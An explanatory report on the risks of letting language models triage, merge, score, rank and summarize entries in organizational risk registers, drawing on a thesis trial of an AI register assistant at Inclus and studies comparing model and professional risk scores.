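# Risks of Letting AI Systems Set Priorities in Institutional Risk Registers

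## Risk registers and the points where a language model can change them

A risk register is an organization's list of the things that could go wrong for it. Each entry usually has a likelihood, an impact, an owner (the named person responsible for it) and planned actions. Companies, hospitals, government departments and building projects keep registers. Large organizations keep several, and move the worst risks from project registers up to the register for the whole organization. Boards usually read only the top entries, or a report based on them, and give money and attention mostly to the risks they find there.

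Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the clerical work behind risk registers. They can read incident reports, draft entries, merge duplicates, propose scores and write the page that goes to the board. All of these jobs affect which dangers leaders hear about, including dangers from AI itself. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for influence over which questions people consider, as distinct from how they decide them. Any person or model that orders a list for readers who stop after five lines has some of that influence.

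### What a register contains and who fills it in

The UK Government's project delivery guidance lists the fields of a typical risk register. An entry has a code, a date, the name of whoever raised the risk, a description that separates cause, event and impact, a category, and an owner. It also has scores for likelihood and impact, the rating that follows from them, the planned response, the rating expected to remain once the response is in place, and a target rating. Another field, "velocity", records how quickly the risk would affect the project's objectives if it occurred.

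Anyone with a legitimate interest may raise a risk. In practice, most risks come from the body paying for the work or the team doing it, either in planning workshops or when someone notices a problem along the way. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's handbook for departments and public bodies, divides the remaining work between managers, who own the risks their activities create; specialist risk staff, who support and monitor the managers; and internal auditors, who independently evaluate the whole arrangement.

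### How two scores become a rank

On the usual five-by-five grid, someone gives each risk a likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (almost certain) and an impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical). The risk score is the product:

score = likelihood × impact

The risk score runs from 1 to 25, and the organization sorts its risks by it. The Orange Book tells assessors to rate the impact of the worst credible case. The organization then compares the score with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

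A department's risk register may have hundreds of entries, but its board will discuss only a handful of "principal risks", which could seriously damage the department's performance or reputation. The cut-off is the point on the list below which items get no further attention. The Government Finance Function's *Good Practice Guide* (2021) on risk reporting gives some protection to items near the cut-off. Risk teams should report to the board at least quarterly. When they want to drop, merge or downgrade a principal risk, they should give senior leaders their reasons in a "risk moderation" report. Risks that fall short of the threshold can go on a "risk radar", a watch list for emerging threats.

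These rules are sensible, but the moderation report covers only changes to the set of principal risks. A risk that never scored high enough to enter the set can stay outside it without anyone recording why.

### The faults registers have without AI

Any fair judgement of a model's effect on a register needs a baseline, and the baseline is not very good.

Some of the problems with risk scores are arithmetic. Multiplying likelihood by impact on a five-by-five grid gives only 14 different scores for 25 cells, so ties are common, and the tied risks may be very different. Suppose a likelihood of 3 means a 30% chance in a year and a 5 means 90%, while an impact of 3 costs £1 million and a 5 costs £50 million. A risk with likelihood 3 and impact 5 scores 15, as does one with likelihood 5 and impact 3, but the first has an expected cost of £15 million and the second £0.9 million.

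Multiplying likelihood by impact also magnifies small disagreements, because a one-step change in either rating moves the score by the value of the other. For a catastrophe with impact 5, each step of likelihood therefore changes the score by five points, and people usually have the least data on the likelihood of rare catastrophes. Assessors also tend to put risks in the middle of the grid, and the UK Government recommends scales with uneven steps to counter this.

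Register entries also go out of date. The Institute of Internal Auditors, in *Enhanced ERM and strategic decision-making*, lists timely risk assessment among three areas where ERM programmes need to improve. (ERM, or enterprise risk management, is the practice of managing all of an organization's risks together.) If a team updates its register every quarter, an entry about a supplier can remain for most of a quarter after the organization has dropped that supplier.

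Office politics can also distort scores. A manager may score a risk low because a high score looks like an admission of failure, or high because high scores attract budget. The Orange Book warns that the person leading risk management should not be "unduly influenced by their own interests or by others", and it requires that boards get unbiased information. The warning presumably reflects real cases, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

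*Risk response often doesn't match the threat or the opportunity*, an article in the Journal of Accountancy, reports on the latest annual survey by the American accountants' institute AICPA and North Carolina State University, which covered 331 senior executives and board members. Of these, 74% said their organization had had a significant operational surprise in the past five years, and only 30% called its risk oversight mature or robust. The figures don't show how many of the surprises were already in a register, below the cut-off, when they happened.

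### Five points of entry

Before entering and scoring a risk, staff collect signals from incident reports, complaints, audit findings and news. There are too many items to examine them all, so a model can do the triage, sorting them by urgency. If the model discards a real warning, the risk never enters the register, and people who work on the register later have no score to correct. A model that turns every complaint into a possible risk gives staff a longer list to check in the same number of hours.

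Writing and merging entries looks harmless by comparison, and researchers have published a fairly detailed design for it. In *A Large Language Model-based Method for Standardizing Heterogeneous Risk Registers*, Marchetti, Varshney and colleagues (2026) converted five registers, with 110 entries in total, from fields as different as cybersecurity and local government into a common format. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025) inferred any missing owner, category or project stage from the entry's description. It also added a few words to distinguish risks with identical descriptions, and corrected spelling. The team used fixed rules instead of the model to copy or rescale scores and to multiply likelihood by severity, reasoning that a model given too much freedom might rewrite fields needlessly or infer things that the source does not support.

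The method reached about 90% accuracy. The common format has nine core fields, so if that rate held for each field, an average entry would contain about one mistake. Newer models may well do better. Naming the wrong owner is one of the worse mistakes, because the register then assigns the risk to someone who may have no power to deal with it.

Leaving related entries separate can hide a serious risk, and so can merging them. Three entries about the same weak supplier, each scoring 8 or 9, may all stay below the cut-off even though together they deserve the board's attention. The Government Finance Function therefore wants risk teams to look for such groups. But if a model merges a severe, specific hazard into a broad entry called "equipment faults", the hazard no longer appears as a separate item, and the broad entry may keep its old, lower score. Some commercial tools, such as the assistant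 in the risk software Inclus, work directly on the register, so a bad merge changes the record that everyone else uses.

Scoring is the easiest of the five points to illustrate. An invented water company has twelve risks on its register, and its board reads only the first five. When two risks have the same score, the one with the higher impact is listed first.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Rank |
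|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Burst trunk main | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Shortage of engineers | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3= |
| Chemical supplier fails | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3= |
| Contamination missed by a faulty sensor | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Late customer bills | 5 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Drought restrictions | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Reservoir project overruns | 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Pension shortfall | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
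| Procurement fraud | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Loss of an office lease | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Dam failure | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Now suppose a model scores the same list. It agrees with the staff on everything except the contamination risk, whose impact it rates 4, a defensible rating one point below the staff's. The risk's score drops from 15 to 12, level with drought restrictions, and late customer bills move up to fifth place. The board spends ten minutes on billing. Nobody has decided to ignore contamination, but the board sees only five items and can't tell that it has been left off. The engineer who would have argued for a 5 has no reason to think the rating needs defending.

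A tired analyst could have entered the same 4. The human version of the table already ranks a dam failure last, below the loss of an office lease, simply because the scores are multiplied. A model might have flagged that ranking, since it has no department to protect and can reread all twelve entries every night. Researchers have begun to measure how far models and professionals differ when they score the same security risks. The example shows only that a difference of one step on one scale, for one risk out of twelve, is enough to change the ranking.

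Ranking is a separate step from scoring, although people often treat them as one. Someone has to decide how to break ties, whether some categories count for more, and where to set the cut-offs. Marchetti and colleagues, using a longer scale than 1 to 25, labelled scores of 56 or more High and scores from 20 to below 56 Medium, a convention they set for their case study. Moving a cut-off changes what leaders see without changing any score. If the ranking follows a formula, anyone can rerun it. If a manager instead pastes the register into a chatbot and asks for the top five risks, the model may sort by score, or it may pick the five that sound most serious in the text. A vividly worded entry could then displace a dull one with a higher score.

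The last step is summarizing the register for leaders. An error there doesn't change the register, so auditors who checked only the register would miss it. The contamination entry can have the right score and rank while the board paper says that the risk is "under review" and omits that the sensor has failed twice. The Government Finance Function wants reports to state clearly when an analysis rests on limited, partial or unverified data, but a summarizer asked for one crisp paragraph may cut that statement.

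An auditor can compare a summary with its register, or ask a second person to rescore a risk. A warning that the model filtered out during collection is much harder to find, because it appears only in the raw reports, and the organization bought the model so that staff would not have to read them.

### How people respond to a machine's list

The effect of a model's error also depends on how people respond to the list. Automation bias, which is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act on a real problem because the system did not flag it, as when the water company's board never asked about contamination. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as the board would if it moved money from water testing to billing because the list's order had changed. Omission errors are probably harder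 to notice in a register, since a commission error leaves a decision that someone can question.

People also err by trusting algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a manager might strike out a model's sound warning about the dam on the grounds that a machine cannot know the site. Experimenters have studied both tendencies among people who work in defence and intelligence.

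A second opinion on a risk score helps only if it can differ from the first. Judges or models have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same items. If a model gives contamination a 4 and a copy of that model reviews the score, the copy will probably find it reasonable too. A workshop of engineers who trained together has a milder form of this problem, because their shared errors affect fewer organizations than those of a single model, which may be scoring registers for hundreds.

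### How many organizations use AI for this work

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many institutions use language models in their risk registers. The closest figures come from an April 2026 member survey by Airmic, the British association of risk and insurance managers. In Airmic's *Mind the Gap* (2026), 26% of respondents had adopted generative AI, and a further 56% thought they were likely to within two years. A year earlier, only 2% had fully implemented it. More than a quarter were using no AI at all, and about as many said that it had yet to deliver measurable value. Members who did see value saw it mostly in document review, reporting and workflow automation, and less often in risk identification or scoring.

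With only 53 responses, the 26% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way even if the sample were random, and the respondents were volunteers. Riskonnect, which sells risk software, was a partner in the survey. Still, the result is consistent with other evidence. *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption* (Ye, 2026) reports that enterprise-risk teams in a benchmarking study were still testing most of their uses of AI in September. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. That figure covers all uses, so the share using generative AI on a risk register cannot be larger.

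In finance, the operational-risk association ORX held discussions with risk leaders between April and June 2026. ORX's *AI Strategy for Operational & Non-Financial Risk* (2026) describes most firms as somewhere between using AI to save time and using it to improve the work, on evidence that is "largely anecdotal". Some leaders worried that AI would generate more findings than their firms could validate, and that staff would lose the expertise to challenge its output. ORX added that it would probably have reached different conclusions six months earlier.

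All of these surveys depend on respondents knowing that they use AI. Airmic reported that nearly one in four of its respondents had data-analytics or AI-powered platforms, but thought this figure probably understated their exposure, because vendors are adding AI features to risk software that organizations already have.

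## An assistant that edits the register

Inclus, a Finnish company, is one of the vendors adding AI to risk software. Its clients' staff meet in online workshops, where they propose risks, score them and comment on the scores. *Using generative AI in the risk assessment process* (Begantsova, Echriti and colleagues, 2024) reports hundreds, and potentially thousands, of scores and comments for one project. Inclus was already using a language model to summarize them. A year later Alexander Westergård, who worked at the company, built an assistant that proposes changes to the register itself. Westergård's master's thesis at Aalto University, *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant* (2025), describes the design and a trial on Inclus's own register.

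### What the assistant reads and what it can change

The user types requests into a chat window. The assistant can also draw on the register, files the user supplies, such as PDFs, and a store of about 30 documents. For each risk, it can read the name, description, category, tags and planned tasks, as well as participants' scores and comments. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used Google's Gemini for files and images. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

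The document store uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. The software splits each document into chunks of at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers and adds them to what the model reads. This works well for narrow questions but badly for questions about a whole report, because the model receives only a few fragments.

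The choice of documents also affects which risks the assistant suggests. About a third of the documents in the store were Inclus's own policies and handbooks. Most of the rest were general reports from bodies such as NATO, the World Economic Forum and large insurers. Westergård concedes that most of the files contained little about Inclus's own situation. A model that searches such a store for new risks will tend to find ones that insurers have already publicized.

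The assistant has nine tools. Four look things up by listing the categories, listing the risks, showing one risk in full or searching the document store. The other five propose edits to add a risk, add an assessment, remove a risk, rewrite a description or rename a risk. No tool merges entries, so the assistant does this by proposing a new, broader entry and the removal of the old ones. It has to give a reason for every removal, but for merged entries the only reason it gave was that it had combined them.

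Nothing changes until a user accepts the proposal, edits it or turns it down. Westergård's reasons for this rule are that the model may make things up and that staff who have had no part in deciding about a risk are less likely to act on it.

### The trial at Inclus

Inclus reviewed its register twice in the first half of 2025, first without the assistant and then with it. It invited 17 people to each round, and 12 took part. The register had 58 risks at the start and was in poor shape. Nine risks had no description. "Reputation risk" and "Negative public perception" were separate entries. One entry covered IT risk in general, while another was about the software team getting too many requests.

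After the second round, 35 risks remained. The assistant had proposed, and its users had approved, merging 30 entries into 9, removing 8, adding 6 and rewording or renaming 20. The merges, removals and rewordings covered all 58 original entries, so none reached the second round of scoring in its original form.

Westergård was the assistant's developer and main user, and accepted the suggestions that changed the register most, with minor edits. Colleagues who knew the subjects had the final say. When the assistant suggested ten new risks, they added three as written, added four after merging, and rejected three. The chief executive said that work on the register that used to take two days now took minutes.

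The assistant made some clumsy mistakes, such as listing the risks correctly but miscounting them. When asked what to remove, it named 18 risks, ten of which it had suggested itself. Other mistakes were harder to spot. It supported a sentence about customer relationships by citing a European Commission report on cross-border risks, which doesn't discuss them, though reviewers caught that error. The assistant also proposed dropping a risk because it "may no longer be relevant if international registration concerns are addressed", when it should have suggested checking whether anyone had addressed those concerns.

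Staff liked the result. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average rating of whether the register covered all relevant risks rose from 3.43 to 4.29, even though the register had 23 fewer entries. Only eight people answered the questionnaire in the first round and seven in the second. Westergård reports statistically significant gains on four of nine questions, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine questions at once. The trial also had no comparison group, so staff might have been just as satisfied if a colleague had spent two days removing duplicates.

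Ratings of coverage are weak evidence because people can't easily rate the absence of a risk they haven't thought of. Engineers who used LASAR, a hazard-analysis tool from Fraunhofer IESE, reported more confidence in the quality of their analysis, but a well-written list would raise their confidence even if it had a gap in it. Westergård thinks the mergers and rewording at Inclus lost no relevant topic. That may be right, but nobody from outside the company checked.

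### Influence without a final say

Staff could refuse any edit, but political scientists have long argued that having the final say is only part of control. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by who won public disputes. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine discussion to safe issues, so that threatening ones never come up for decision. They included groups that do this without realizing it, so their argument does not depend on motives.

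Critics objected that researchers can't observe a decision that never took place. That is less of a problem with an assistant like the one at Inclus, since the software can log every deletion and merger it proposes, although it can't log risks the model never suggested.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied a milder form of influence in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news coverage available to those voters. For the major issues, the correlation was 0.97. Editors may have been covering what voters already cared about. But in later experiments by Shanto Iyengar and colleagues, people spent a week watching news bulletins altered to give certain issues extra coverage, and came to rate some of those issues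 as more important.

Each edit the assistant makes to the register can influence the board. Deleting an entry removes it from the board's discussion. Merging entries does the same to any risk that loses its own line. Adding a risk may push another out of the top five.

Renaming an entry affects how much attention it gets. If the assistant changes the water company's "Contamination missed by a faulty sensor" to "Sensor reliability", the scores stay the same, but the entry now looks like a job for the maintenance department.

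Before the assistant was introduced, administrators at Inclus could already rename, archive or delete risks, and usually did so in response to colleagues' comments. Westergård writes that in the second round, the assistant's recommendations strongly influenced which risks they changed. The wording of the request also matters, because a user who asks which risks to remove will get a list even if the register is not too long.

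### How a merger can hide the rarer danger

Suppose a hospital sends its board every risk that scores 10 or more. Its register has two entries about oxygen, and an assistant proposes to combine them.

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen cylinders arrive late | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Piped oxygen supply fails | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Merged entry: "Interruptions to oxygen supply" | 3 | 3 | 9 |

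The proposal to merge the two entries looks like a sensible way to tidy the register, and the new description mentions both problems. Staff then give the merged entry a score between the two old ones, so the failure of the piped supply drops off the board's list. The purchasing manager, who owned the cylinder entry, becomes the owner of the new one and negotiates a better delivery contract. At the next review the hospital marks the action as complete, although nobody has inspected the pipes.

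Something similar to the scoring step happened at Inclus. In all four mergers that Westergård shows in detail, staff rated the new entry near the middle of the old ratings. In three of them, the old entries had similar scores, so little changed. The other merger combined four entries that described one problem at different scales. Westergård counts the middling scores as a gain in consistency, which is reasonable for true duplicates, but a middling score understates the worst entry when the entries differ in severity.

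Combining the higher likelihood with the higher impact would be no better, because the hospital's merged entry would score 20, which treats a failure of the piped oxygen supply as being as likely as a late van. A safer rule is to keep the higher of the two original scores, here 10. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) used that rule to pool overlapping hazards from several models. The rule keeps oxygen on the board's list but doesn't correct the wrong owner or the wrong action, so a severe danger is usually better left on its own line.

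### How complete are lists written by models?

If staff also rely on a model to think of new risks, the risks it omits matter as much as those it merges. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, by Collier, Gruss and Abrahams of Radford University and Virginia Tech, examines ChatGPT 3.5's answers about six kinds of consumer product, including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. In November 2023 the researchers asked the model how each product could fail or injure someone, then sent its answers to product-safety professionals. Thirteen professionals returned 24 assessments, covering five of the products.

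The professionals rated the completeness of the list of failures as good or better in 79% of the assessments, and several were surprised by how much it covered. They thought less of the numerical scores. One reviewer noticed that the fire extinguisher list left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that outside inspectors have to check it regularly. Others found the output too general, and one wrote that the advice on hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane.

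Rewording the prompts did not fix these weaknesses. Collier and colleagues also tried ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and found that each covered some hazards that others missed. The reviewers had no human-written list for comparison, so the 79% measures their satisfaction, and the share of real hazards that ChatGPT found is unknown.

Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, compared a model's list of hazards with one by experts. Its tool turns an engineer's short description of a system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, waits for the engineer to correct them, and only then proposes hazards, drawing on a store of safety documents. The institute's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes the test case for its methods, an assembly process in which a robotic arm works with a person while a mobile robot brings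 the parts.

SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports that, on a small manufacturing case, the tool produced hazards that were better and more organized than an ordinary chatbot's, with less work for experts than a traditional workshop. Its list was still less complete than the one experts made alone. The summary gives no sample size, model name or figure for the gap, so a current model might well have closed it. An earlier paper about the tool, Kreutz, Drabek and Beck's *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*, warned against over-reliance and recommended working in rounds with an engineer rather than generating a complete analysis at once.

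Newer models still tend to leave out the particulars. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases from a collection of 3,000 that car-safety engineers had analysed. Every case involved a car applying power when it shouldn't, but the road, weather and traffic varied. Another model marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

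Given three worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the fault would lead to an accident in that particular setting was 0.20. In one case, the engineers had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and a vehicle ahead. The scenario as Wu and colleagues print it includes the 33 metres but no hill, so at least part of the difference seems to come from things the engineers knew and the model could not have known. Risk registers have the same problem, because staff know a lot about their own sites that nobody has written down.

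### Risks that the experts had missed

People working without a model also write incomplete lists, and Nair and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can add to them. They worked with the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system that automates radiotherapy planning. Experts had already analysed its possible failures, and one of their studies had found 290. Six physicists and software developers, along with quality engineers, then looked for more with four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two with downloadable weights.

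The models produced 190 candidates. The team threw out 67 duplicates and 44 items that were irrelevant or too vague, which left 79 that the earlier analyses did not contain. It scored these without looking at the models' own scores. Most were minor, but three passed the threshold for high risk, and all three were about responsibility. Staff might skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it, they might leave a check to a colleague without saying so, or nobody might be assigned to check the outlines that the software draws on a patient's scan. Users at two South African centres found these risks plausible, although they said local safeguards made them less likely.

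This is a real benefit, and the six additions at Inclus are a smaller example. But the team also contributed. Everyone on it had at least three years' experience with the system, and some gave the models the system's manuals or steered them towards particular kinds of failure. Nobody asked a similar team to look again without models, so people might have found some of the 79 anyway. The top-scoring risk also resembles one from an earlier study, though Nair and colleagues argue that its cause is different.

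The team also discarded some items as too vague or implausible, including staff hesitating to raise concerns or ask questions. That item seems closely related to the three risks at the top of the team's list.

### Do suggestions change what people think?

A user can turn down a suggestion and still be influenced by it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way.

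Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions, and warning them about it did not remove the attitude shift.

These results probably apply only partly to risk staff. The participants were members of the public, writing for a few minutes about something they were not responsible for, and the researchers had biased the assistants on purpose. An engineer who has run a treatment plant for ten years has firmer views about contamination and has to defend the register to colleagues. But the same engineer may know very little about pension shortfalls or procurement fraud, and one person often uses an assistant for entries on all of these. Westergård, for example, was not an expert in several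 of the categories at Inclus. On unfamiliar subjects, an assistant that writes the whole entry could have more influence than one that finishes a sentence. No experiments seem to have tested this with people who keep risk registers.

### Listing risks before seeing the model's list

An obvious safeguard is for staff to write down the risks they see before they read the model's list. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) works out mathematically how much this might help. Siddique argues that a model's list narrows a reviewer's search in three ways. Reviewers think within its categories, spend most of their time checking what is already there, and doubt any risk they find that the model did not list. Managers who have seen a draft produced in minutes also allow less time for the review.

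Suppose that a person working alone finds a share *h* of the hazards and a model finds a share *m*. If the model writes the list and the person reviews it, then

share found = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *t* × *h*

Here *s* is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after they see the list, and *t* is the fraction of the normal time that managers allow. Siddique sets *h* at 0.85, *m* at 0.65 and *t* at 0.6. Multiplying the three narrowing effects, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, gives an *s* of 0.168. The pair finds 68% of the hazards, which is fewer than the person would have found alone.

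If the person writes a list first and the model then looks for gaps,

share found = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *f* × *m*

The person accepts a fraction *a* of the model's good suggestions, and the model retains a fraction *f* of its ability after seeing the person's list. If *a* and *f* are both 0.7, the person and model together find 90%.

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations rather than measuring them, and the result depends heavily on them. If seeing the model's list did not narrow the search at all, and the reviewer had the normal amount of time, reviewing would find 95% and be the better method. The comparison is also uneven, since the reviewer loses 40% of the normal time and the person who lists first loses none. With the full time for both, listing first finds 90% and reviewing finds 70%. With the same cut for both, listing first finds 67% and reviewing finds 68%. An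 organization that asks for a list first but allows only ten minutes for it may therefore gain nothing.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues provide some experimental support in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). With 199 participants, they tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI's advice about meals, such as asking for their own answer first. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff may dislike them too. Choosing an ingredient is also a much narrower task than listing a hospital's risks.

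An easier option is to have the assistant ask afterwards what it missed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) includes instructions for a hazard assistant to invite additions after each part of its analysis and to name areas where it may have missed something. However, the engineer has already read the model's list by then, and the model chooses which areas to mention.

Even if staff list the dangers first, the assistant can still change or remove entries later. The staff at Inclus had in effect listed first, since their register went back to 2021, and the assistant's edits still changed or removed every entry in it. The hospital's staff would have written down the failure of the piped oxygen supply, but a merger with another entry could still have hidden it. Staff therefore need to keep their original list and check what happened to each item. Any danger that lost its own line, or whose score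 fell in a merger, should get its own line back unless someone who understands the danger agrees to the change.

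## Five models and fifty professionals score the same security risks

A danger listed in the register can still fail to reach the board if its score is too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) is the closest comparison of scores from models and people. Five language models and 50 professionals answered the same 18 security questions, and on average the models rated the risk lower than the professionals did on every question.

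### A supplier's questionnaire

The raters took the role of security analysts at a medium-sized company with sensitive customer data. In the scenario, a supplier wanted access to the company's network and had answered 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security safeguards. The raters rated the risk of each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

Pinto and colleagues invented the supplier but modelled its answers on real questionnaires, in which suppliers tend to describe their security favourably and admit a few weaknesses. The invented supplier claims, for example, that all its computers have antimalware software, but admits that its inventory covers only about 85% of the software it uses.

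The team recruited the 50 volunteer professionals through social networks, universities and companies. Thirty-two were senior staff or specialists. Only 21 worked in information security, five of them in risk management, and most of the others had different technology jobs. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model rated the questions five times in separate conversations, and the team averaged the results.

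### How far apart the ratings were

The professionals' average rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94, a gap of 1.66 points. The table's last column applies an arbitrary cut-off of 3 to each group's average for each question.

| Raters | Average rating | Questions at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff and specialists (32) | 3.87 | 17 of 18 |
| All professionals (50) | 3.60 | 17 |
| Less senior staff (18) | 3.12 | 11 |
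| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 2 |

A company that followed up only on answers rated 3 or higher would therefore have investigated nearly all of them if it used the professionals' ratings, but between two and five if it used a model's.

Pinto and colleagues used paired t-tests to check whether each gap was too consistent across the 18 questions to be due to chance. Almost every comparison gave a p-value below 0.001. The exception was ChatGPT against the less senior staff, where the gap was 0.2 points. The researchers write that every model differed significantly from this group, but their table gives p = 0.32 for ChatGPT.

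These tests treat the questions as the sample, so they don't show whether another 50 professionals would have given similar ratings. The professionals disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. If people's averages vary as much as their single ratings, which is a pessimistic assumption, the average of 50 randomly chosen people would be uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. The overall gap of 1.66 is well outside that range, but ChatGPT's gap of 0.68 is not.

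### Shift, order and compression

How scores differ affects which risks a board sees. Suppose experts score five risks from 0 to 10, and the board sees every risk scored 6 or higher.

| Risk | Experts | Uniform shift | Changed order | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Power failure | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Supplier failure | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Staff error | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
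| Late invoices | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A uniform shift lowers every score by two points. The order stays the same, but only data theft reaches the board. Adding two points to each score would correct this, and so would sending the board the top three risks whatever their scores.

A change in the order of the risks is harder to notice, and adjusting the scale cannot correct it. Power failure and staff error have swapped scores, so the board still sees three risks and the average score is the same, but it discusses staff error and never hears about power failure.

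Compression pulls scores towards the middle. Data theft now looks no worse than a power failure, and a company rule that sends any risk scoring 8 or more straight to the chief executive would never apply. Stretching the scores back out would help only partly, because it can't separate risks that have become tied.

### Which of these the study found

Most of the disagreement arose because the models gave consistently lower ratings than the professionals. Adding 1.66 points to the models' average rating on each question would cut the typical difference from 1.66 points to about 0.4. But the right correction depends on the model. ChatGPT's ratings would need 0.68 points added and DeepSeek's 2.10, so a company's correction could be badly wrong if its software vendor switched models.

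The models and the professionals ranked the questions in a similar order, especially at the top. The five questions that the professionals rated highest, on software inventory, vulnerability management, suppliers, data recovery and staff training, also had the five highest average ratings from the models.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.81, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. It falls to 0.66 without the software inventory, which both groups rated highest.

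The models' average ratings were also closer to the senior group's than the less senior staff's were, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.75. The less senior staff also left data recovery and staff training out of their top five. Averages from only 18 people are imprecise, but a company without senior security staff might have come closer to a senior ranking by asking the models than by asking its own people.

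The order changed more lower down the list. The table shows the four questions with the widest gaps, then the three with the narrowest.

| Question | Professionals | Models | Gap | Professionals' rank | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6= | 17 |
| Secure configuration | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6= | 14 |
| Antimalware | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 9 | 13 |
| Browsers and email | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8 | 12 |
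| Software inventory | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppliers | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Staff training | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 4= | 2 |

The hardware inventory fell from joint sixth to 17th, but nine of the professionals' averages lie between 3.3 and 3.7, and another 50 people might have ranked those nine items differently. Senior staff ranked the hardware inventory ninth, and less senior staff ranked it second.

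Pinto and colleagues suggest that models may assess external threats, such as those from suppliers, better than internal ones. That doesn't fit the result for staff training, an internal matter where the gap was narrowest. Alternatively, the models may have accepted the supplier's reassurances without discounting them, as people who have dealt with suppliers may do. The supplier's answers are almost entirely reassuring on the four questions with the widest gaps. By contrast, it admits that its software inventory is incomplete and trains its staff only once a year. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when raters get an independent auditor's findings instead.

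The study shows no compression in the models' scores. Their averages ranged from 1.1 to 4.3, a slightly wider range than the professionals' 2.9 to 5.5. But the study hardly tested severe risks, because the supplier's answers were mostly good. In a preliminary check, the researchers also had the models rate a supplier that answered "no" to everything, and judged the ratings coherent but did not publish them.

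### Compression in other kinds of scoring

Better evidence on compression comes from education. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 models with downloadable weights score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Every model compressed the scale. Essays that human raters gave a 6 averaged 4.0 from the models, and those they gave a 1 averaged 2.2. If models treat risks in the same way, the most severe risks in a register will lose the most points.

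The researchers corrected much of this by basing new scores on essay length and the average of the three best models, and using 100 essays with human scores to set the cutoff for each grade. The share of the strongest essays that got a 5 or 6 rose from 9% with the best single model to 71%. A risk team could try something similar with old entries, though few registers contain many extreme scores to learn from.

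*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes the same tendency in three models that scored drawings on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 often didn't give a 5 to drawings that deserved one, even though it was willing to use the score. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 that deserved a 5.

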